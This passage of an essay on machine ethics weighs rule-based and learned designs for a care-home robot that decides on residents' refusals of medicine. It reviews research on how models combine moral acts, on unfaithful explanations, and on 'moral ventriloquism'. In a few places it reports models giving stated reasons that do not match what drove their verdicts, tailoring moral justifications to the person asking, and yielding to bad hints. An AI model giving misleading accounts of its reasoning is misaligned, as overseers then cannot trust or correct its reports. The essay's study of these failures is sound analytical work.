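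Moral judgement also requires weighing considerations after listing them. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and others in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Such a model might list every reason for respecting a resident's refusal and then reach a different verdict because she had mentioned her grandson. In a hybrid system, the people who write the rules could still use the model's lists. They could ask it what matters when a resident refuses medicine and check whether R1 to R3 account for each point, without letting it decide any case.

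#### How models combine good and bad acts

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly studied whether a model's judgement of a person follows from its judgements of each thing the person has done. If it does, someone could score each act and calculate the judgement of the person from those scores. MedEthEx's critics imagine that it treats duties this way.

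They had ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide again and again which of two people was morally better. At first, the description of each person contained a single act. From the results, they calculated a rating for each of 229 acts, using Elo, the system that chess players use. They then described 160 people by two acts each and calculated ratings for these people in the same way. For each model, they fitted a line:

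rating of person = α + β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2)

On average, this sum explained 73% of the variation in the models' ratings of people, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All ten models were therefore fairly consistent, considering that they were not told to use a sum.

The rest of the variation is partly systematic. Suppose one person risks her life to save a stranger and also jumps a queue, while another performs two small kindnesses. If the ratings of their acts have nearly the same sum, a judge that added the ratings would rate the two people alike. But all ten models rated people of the first type higher, a difference that Zhang and colleagues call an extremity premium. It averaged 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

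The premium is small, but a weighted sum of a model's scores for single acts would differ from the same model's overall judgement in a predictable direction. Using several models wouldn't help much, because they share the tendency. When 25 people judged five pairs of this kind, they were divided, whereas all ten models favoured the same person in every pair. With so few people and pairs, this is only weak evidence that models can agree with each other far more than people do.

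None of this measures whether the models are right. A judge can add up the ratings of individual acts perfectly even if those ratings are terrible, and people who give extra weight to an act of great courage aren't obviously making a mistake.

### From law to ethics

The tests differ in subject and in what a high score would mean:

| Test | Subject | Where the facts come from | What the score measures |
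|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | everyday morality | the model's reading of a short description | agreement with people |
| COMETH | morality | a language model's list of features, which nobody scored | agreement with the majority of about 17 people |
| DeonticBench | law and airline policy | the model's reading of a written case | facts and rule application together |
| Simpson and colleagues, 225 cases | law, insurance and an invented statute | completed fields | rule application |
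| Simpson and colleagues, LegalBench | law | a language model's reading of a written case | facts and rule application together |
| Zhu and Lazar | moral dilemmas | a written description | overlap with philosophers' checklists |
| Zhang and colleagues | moral character | written acts | consistency |

GenEth, whose answers matched 88% of the ethicists' answers, belongs with the tests of agreement, and people entered its facts by hand.

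Results on rule application carry over from law to ethics almost completely. An inference engine processes `hours >= 1000` and `serious_harm` the same way, and a language model that misses an exception in an insurance policy will probably also miss one in a care home's policy on refusals. But the home's rules would have to be as explicit as the insurance policy. A rule like "respect residents' wishes where possible" has no fixed consequences, so no one could score how well a program applied it.

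The legal results on facts apply less well to a care home robot, because in all of these tests someone had already described the situation in clear writing. In the immigration set, for example, a language model and human editors had prepared a short account of each case, without the office's reasoning. A robot must work from sound and pictures, and some of its predicates, such as `competent`, involve a judgement that "filing status" does not. A care home should therefore expect an error rate above the 5% found on written legal cases, which is probably near the best it could hope for.

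Agreement hardly carries over. If a program calculates the wrong tax, the statute proves it wrong, even if most people would prefer the lower amount. No comparable authority settles whether the robot should report a competent woman's refusal. A program could apply R1 perfectly to correct facts, and the residents could still think the rule was wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap of this kind even for simple rules about dogs and clothing.

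A care home could measure all three separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it examines 200 recorded refusals. A nurse finds that the learned component got every fact right in 160 of them, and a group of staff and residents agrees with the verdict in 152 of these. In the other 40, at least one fact was wrong, but the group still agrees with the verdict in 30, for instance because R2 would have sent a nurse anyway. Overall agreement is 182 out of 200, or 91%, which is similar to Delphi's score. Nobody could tell from that figure alone that the robot had misread one conversation in five, because the group agreed with most of those verdicts anyway. The eight disagreements in which every fact was right are the ones to show to the rule writers, once somebody has rerun those cases to confirm that the engine applied the rules correctly.

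## Explanation, correction and moral authority

Suppose a resident has refused her thyroid tablet every morning for three weeks, and the robot has accepted each refusal. A nurse notices that she has become tired and slow, and looks up the latest verdict:

```
accept_refusal                               R1
    refuses, competent, informed             learned component, day 21, 08:10
    not serious_harm                         pharmacist, day 1: one missed dose is harmless
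```

People who judged any one of these mornings by itself would probably have agreed with the robot, so testing whether people agreed with it might never have revealed the problem.

### What the proof trace leaves out

The trace accounts for everything the engine did. The nurse can remove a fact, rerun the program and see whether the verdict changes. But the trace ends at the words "learned component", and she couldn't work out from a printout of the network's calculations why it classified the resident as informed.

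The trace doesn't justify R1 either. If the resident's daughter asks why nobody called a nurse for three weeks, "R1 applied" is a poor answer. The rule writers' reasons for R1 would be a better one, but the home has them only if somebody wrote them down.

Even the word `informed` in the trace can mislead. *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) discusses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A child learns to continue the series 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding 2. When she starts at 1000, she writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and says she is doing what she did before. Her earlier answers also fit the rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that, so other people have to correct her.

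A network trained on recordings labelled `informed` may have a similar problem. It may have learned to detect whether a resident answers in full sentences, which could match the label on every training recording. The trace would still print `informed`, and the staff would discover the difference only when they tested the network on somebody who talks fluently about a drug she doesn't understand.

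### Whether stated reasons match verdicts

A language model can write a reason for each fact it reports, and an end-to-end model can write one for its whole verdict. A nurse may prefer these reasons to a trace of the rules, because they are in plain English and also cover the network's output, which a trace can't explain. However, the reasons are themselves generated text, and the factors they mention may have had little effect on the verdict.

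*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects examples of models leaving things out of the intermediate steps they write before an answer. In one experiment, reordering the material biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward a particular option, which they often chose, but their explanations never mentioned the order. Those two models are several generations old, and such tricks work less often on newer ones, which makes the tricks less useful as a test. In another example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without noting the change.

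Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

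gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. They helped least with moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes.

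For the ten models listed individually, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The inference engine can't do this. If the trace lists R1, the engine applied R1. Swapping a man for a woman changes the verdict only if a rule mentions sex or the network outputs different facts. The second is a real danger, and the trace wouldn't show it.

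The models are unpredictable partly because they don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, this meant that even a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%, while its explanations produced a gain of 35.6%. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanation therefore contains some information about how it decides, but most of the benefit comes from having any competent explanation of the answer.

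#### High-minded reasons

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies moral explanations specifically, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through keeping to society's rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case of stolen food. They used three kinds of prompt and collected three responses to each, more than 600 in all. A language model then assigned each response to a stage, and the researchers compared three models in this role.

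Kasat and colleagues classified 86% of the models' responses as stage 5 or 6. Only about 20% of people typically reach those stages, and about half are at stage 4. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and changing the prompt made no significant difference. The stage of a model's reasons was related to the action it chose (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, regularly gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The researchers call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without having developed as people do.

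The mismatch between reasons and actions is hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. People at stage 3 and stage 6 can both steal a drug to save a life. The researchers also concede that the highest stages resemble what developers reward in training, that the judging models may favor the same language, and that the cause of a verdict can't be proved from outputs alone. It is better established that almost any recent model can produce high-minded reasons, so a nurse shouldn't trust a verdict more because the explanation mentions dignity.

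The reasons also shift within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), three models reasoned about 1,200 scenarios in four steps, and another model divided 100 points among five moral theories for each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and only 16% to 18% of the answers kept the same one throughout. These figures overstate the instability, because the leading theory averaged under 30 points, when an even split would give each 20, so a small shift could change the leader. In a separate experiment, making models keep to one theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. R1 and R2 also draw on different moral ideas, respect for a decision and prevention of harm, but the home has written down which of them takes priority.

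People's reasons vary too. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements of 500 short moral cases from people and models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of the human judges on 88% to 89% of the cases. When people and models judged an action wrong, they gave their reasons by choosing one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' reasons as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.42 for two people, 0.35 for a person and a model, and 0.69 for two of the leading models. So the models' reasons differed from people's only slightly more than people's differed from each other's, but the leading models' reasons were much more alike. Machidon and colleagues treat these reasons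 as something people can inspect and dispute, not as evidence of what produced the verdict.

### Finding the cause of a wrong verdict

The nurse can use the trace to see where to look for the cause of the verdict in the thyroid case, even if it can't explain the network. She can first check the situation facts against the recording, if the home still has it. If the resident asked "What tablet?", `informed` was false. The nurse then corrects the entry, so R3 applies and the verdict changes to notifying a nurse.

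Preventing the next such mistake takes longer, because developers have to label more recordings and retrain the network that predicts `informed`. The hybrid system therefore needs retraining to correct errors about situation facts, as an end-to-end model does, but developers know which network to retrain and can test it on that one predicate before using it again. If an end-to-end model had output "accept", they couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the resident or given too little weight to her confusion, so they wouldn't know which examples to collect.

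If the recording is fine, the nurse checks the standing fact. The pharmacist may have overlooked another illness that makes every missed dose dangerous for this resident. He changes one entry, and R2 applies the next morning. No other resident's verdicts change, though he should check everyone else with the same illness. An end-to-end model that receives the drug's effects with each case is just as easy to correct. If the model learned those effects in training, nobody can find the wrong fact and edit it. Developers can add a correction to its instructions, but they must then test whether it uses the correction every time.

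In this case, though, all the recorded facts are correct and the rule is at fault. Missing one dose of thyroid hormone does very little harm because the body holds a supply for days, but missing three weeks of it can make her ill. `serious_harm` concerns only the dose on offer, so R1 applied correctly on all 21 mornings. Seo and Thorson give a lighter example of a gap in a set of rules. Before a dinner party, the playwright Jean Kerr gave her sons a list of rules about towels and bicycles, then found that they had eaten the daisies on the table, which the rules had not forbidden.

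#### Side effects of the repair

The obvious repair uses `repeated_refusal`, which R1 to R3 ignore:

```
accept_refusal :- refuses, competent, informed, not serious_harm, not repeated_refusal.
notify_nurse   :- refuses, repeated_refusal.
```

Once the resident has refused, the other four predicates can combine in 16 ways. The old rules accept the refusal in two of these combinations, and the new rules accept it in one. The verdict changes only for a competent, informed resident who has refused the drug before and would come to no serious harm. A short program can list such changes before the robot uses the new rules. Nobody can produce such a list for a retrained end-to-end model, because training adjusts weights that its other verdicts also depend on. Developers can test the model on many cases, but the test covers only those cases.

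The list doesn't show how often the changed case occurs. If ten residents refuse their vitamins every morning, the new rule causes ten calls a day and reports ten private decisions that the home meant to respect. The home can count these cases by running the new rules on the refusals in its log, but the count assumes that residents would have behaved the same way under those rules. A lonely resident may refuse more often once a refusal brings a visitor, and another may take a tablet that makes her dizzy just to avoid a visit. The home would need a trial to detect such changes.

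A narrower fix would be for the pharmacist to enter how many days in a row each resident can safely miss each drug, and for the system to notify the nurse when a run of refusals exceeds that number. This would catch the thyroid case without alerting the nurse to every refused vitamin. However, it would require another entry for each resident and drug, and a rule for counting days when a resident was in hospital.

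An end-to-end language model is quicker to correct, because someone can add "call a nurse if a resident has refused the same drug for a week" to its instructions. The model might also extend the instruction to a resident who has left her breakfast untouched for a week, which no amendment to R1 would do. But it might extend it to cases where nobody wants it. In the test with the spacecraft law, a prompt that reduced one kind of error led the model to wrongly approve 20 people.

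Simply telling a model that it is wrong is a poor way to correct it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without saying why. On factual questions, strong hints corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and changed 31.8% of right answers to wrong ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, so the models followed good and bad hints about equally.

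Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions. The result is weaker than it looks, because even without hints the models matched the official moral answers only 50.3% of the time when choosing between two options. There is little reason to expect models that perform at chance to resist bad hints more than good ones. The models are also fairly old, and the newer ones that Machidon and colleagues tested did far better on questions from the same collection. Still, a care home shouldn't let a visitor change a verdict by claiming that "all the doctors say so". In the hybrid system, such a claim can change a fact if the learned component accepts it, but it can't change a rule.

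### Outdated ethics

In the 1950s, many doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. If a hospital had written this into a rule base and forgotten about it, a robot using those rules would still be hiding diagnoses today, and every step in its proof trace would be valid.

Seo and Thorson argue that ethical rules belong to a community whose members keep discussing them, so the rules' meaning and wording can change. A program that takes no part in the discussion can fall behind. Learned models have the same problem because they learn from past text. Among Seo and Thorson's examples is Switch-C, a Google language model trained on a 2019 snapshot of the web. An estimated 92% of that text was written between 2011 and 2019.

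A new language model will pick up newer attitudes even if nobody has noticed that the old ones are out of date. This is an advantage over a rule base, which changes only when somebody edits it. But nobody decides which attitudes the model picks up, and a change in what people write online isn't always an improvement. A written rule can include the date people approved it. The home could also have each rule expire after two years unless the group renews it. If R1 expired, the robot would notify the nurse of every refusal, which would annoy enough people to get the rule onto the next meeting's agenda. The group might renew it without much thought, but someone could object at the meeting.

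Seo and Thorson also consider an AI that does join the discussion. It could reason much faster than people, and anyone could copy it cheaply, so such systems might soon dominate the debate and move the rules away from human values. A care home can avoid this problem on a smaller scale by letting a language model suggest amendments but not take part in approving them.

### Authorizing a change

If a rule base is easy to edit, people can easily make it worse. During a staff shortage, a manager could add `not night` to R2. The software would accept this line like any other, and the robot would stop reporting dangerous refusals after ten in the evening.

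The home can give different people control over different parts of the system. A nurse who was in the room may correct a situation fact, and the pharmacist may change a standing fact about a drug. Changing rules R1 to R3 would need approval from the people who agreed on them, or from successors in the same roles, including somebody who speaks for the residents. The system should keep every old version and print the version number in each trace. Otherwise a nurse investigating a March verdict may read the June rules and find nothing wrong.

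Some changes must be made before the group can meet. On the day she discovers the thyroid case, the nurse should be able to make the robot report all further refusals of that drug. A temporary change that adds calls is usually safer than one that removes them, so the home could let one nurse add calls for a few days but require the whole group to approve removing any. The temporary rule should expire automatically, because extra calls do some harm by reporting the decisions of competent residents.

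With an end-to-end model, the home can control who adds examples or instructions, but the people who approve a change can't tell what it will do by reading it. If another company runs the model, that company may also change it without asking the home.

### Who writes the rules or labels the data

Somebody has to choose the people who decide what the robot does to residents, whether they are a committee that writes rules or a few hundred people who label examples.

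One argument for written rules is that residents can read them before they move in. A resident who dislikes R2 can say so, and she knows who approved it. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that people can trust a robot only if they know which principles it applies and can predict how it will apply them. They add that designers who write the rules are responsible for them, along with owners who know the rules. If a robot learns its own rules from experience, more of the blame seems to fall on the robot. When the chatbot Tay began to make racist remarks, many people blamed Tay rather than Microsoft. Blaming a chatbot doesn't compensate anyone or make its developers more careful, which is a good reason to prefer written rules.

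Alaieri and Vellino overstate the contrast in one respect. A rule-based robot is predictable only once the facts its rules are applied to are fixed, and in the hybrid design a neural network determines some of those facts.

One argument for learning from many people's judgements is that committees can leave people out. The rule writers may all be educated and healthy, and a resident with a speech difficulty may never be heard. She can still say whether the robot should have called the nurse in a particular case. Hundreds of such judgements can reveal distinctions that no committee thought of. People also don't have to agree on principles first, which is useful if their reasons overlap as little as Machidon and colleagues found.

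Written rules share this last advantage to some extent. One person can accept R2 because it prevents suffering and another because she thinks carers have a duty of care. A stronger objection to counting judgements is that majorities can be wrong about morality. If most labellers shared the prejudice about residents with foreign accents, a model that learned their judgements well would reproduce it. Averaging would hide the views of the labellers who disagreed, and they would have no written policy to contest.

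A home can use the judgements of staff and residents without being bound by them. When the two groups review past refusals so that agreement can be measured, the rule writers can also see where staff and residents disagree with each other. The rule writers would then have to change the rule behind each disputed verdict or explain why they kept it.

### Khalil's case for advice only

Khalil (1993), in *Artificial decision-making and artificial ethics*, argues that managers should use expert systems only as advisers on ethical decisions, because such systems lack human intelligence, lack emotions and values, and may contain intentional or accidental bias. He concludes that "artificial ethics" seems to be science fiction and that managers remain legally and ethically responsible when they use these systems.

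Seo and Thorson describe a case that supports his caution. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report any apparent launch to his superiors. But the alarm had passed some 28 or 29 checks suspiciously fast, and radar operators had reported nothing, so he correctly reported a malfunction instead. A program that followed the order would have reported a launch, because nobody had written an exception for alarms that passed the checks too quickly.

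Khalil's first reason is much weaker now than it was in 1993, because language models can discuss almost any situation a manager can describe. His second reason matters less when people with emotions and values have written the rules and the program only applies them. Bias remains a danger, but managers are biased too, and people can inspect a rule base more easily than a manager's mind.

The strongest reply builds on Hooker and Kim's point that a machine can't always avoid a decision. If the care robot may only advise, it has to tell a nurse about every refusal. That overrules the people who wrote R1, even though no one has argued against it. The restriction may not even keep a person in charge. A nurse who gets 60 recommendations a day, nearly all of them sensible, will probably start to approve them without reading them, and she would then be responsible for decisions she hadn't really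 made.

Khalil's point about responsibility still holds despite this reply. The managers who approve R1 decide in advance what should happen in a class of cases, much as they do when they give a new carer written instructions. They have to answer for those instructions whether a carer or a robot carries them out. Khalil's advice also suits cases outside that class, where nobody has decided in advance what should happen.

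### Whether a machine can be moral

Sparrow (2021) raises a more fundamental objection in *Why machines cannot be moral*, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. He compares three people who let somebody or something else solve a problem. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles has an engineer diagnose his car. Adam's father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, he would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

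Brian and Charles have acted sensibly, but Adam's behaviour seems shallow. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that ethical problems are personal. Anyone competent can do Brian's sum for him, but the decision about Adam's father stays Adam's, whoever advises him. If he later thinks it was wrong, he is the one who will feel remorse. Sparrow doesn't mean that ethics is a matter of opinion, since Adam can't make a choice right just by approving of it.

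Sparrow next turns to *moral authority*, which makes one person's moral advice worth more than another's. Two people can say the same words to Adam, but the words may carry weight only from the one who has had to make such a decision herself. Her life, her face and her tone of voice show that she means what she says and understands what is at stake. A machine has no life of this kind and can't stand behind its words, so it can advise only as a book does. It also can't face a moral decision as its own, because the idea that it might feel remorse makes no sense to us. Sparrow concludes that machines can't be ethical, whether people program them from textbooks or train them on judgements.

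One reply to Sparrow is that people seem to value machines' moral advice. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that people can rate it as highly as a professional ethicist's, or higher. Sparrow could answer that these ratings measure the quality of the words, which he never disputed. The same paper cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This supports Sparrow, because an adviser who gives everyone the reasons they like isn't committed to any of them.

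A better reply is to accept most of his argument but deny that it matters for this kind of system. A traffic light has no life history and will never feel remorse, but drivers are right to stop when it turns red, because its authority comes from the people who made the traffic laws. Similarly, R1 gets whatever authority it has from the people who agreed on it and from the residents' chance to object. The robot only has to apply it correctly. Seo and Thorson quote a similar reply about rule-following, which borrows Alan Turing's phrase "irrelevant disability" for a machine's inability to follow rules as people do. Sparrow himself accepts that designers can make machines that are better or worse at achieving set goals, and that a machine's choices can show people more or less respect. A care home only needs its robot to do well in these two ways.

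His argument still limits what the robot should do. It can tell a resident what her tablet is for, as a leaflet would. But if she is wondering whether to stop all her medicines and let her illness take its course, she needs someone to talk to, and applying R1 correctly would leave her alone with the question. R2 would send a nurse if missing the dose would seriously harm her. Otherwise, the home would need another rule for such conversations.

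We also don't blame the traffic light for an accident. Sparrow holds that designers, users or both are still responsible for what a machine does in a situation they couldn't foresee, and that this may be a strong reason not to use it where the stakes are high. Nobody foresaw three weeks of refused thyroid tablets, but the people who approved R1 still owe the resident an apology, and they can't excuse themselves to her daughter by saying that the robot decided.
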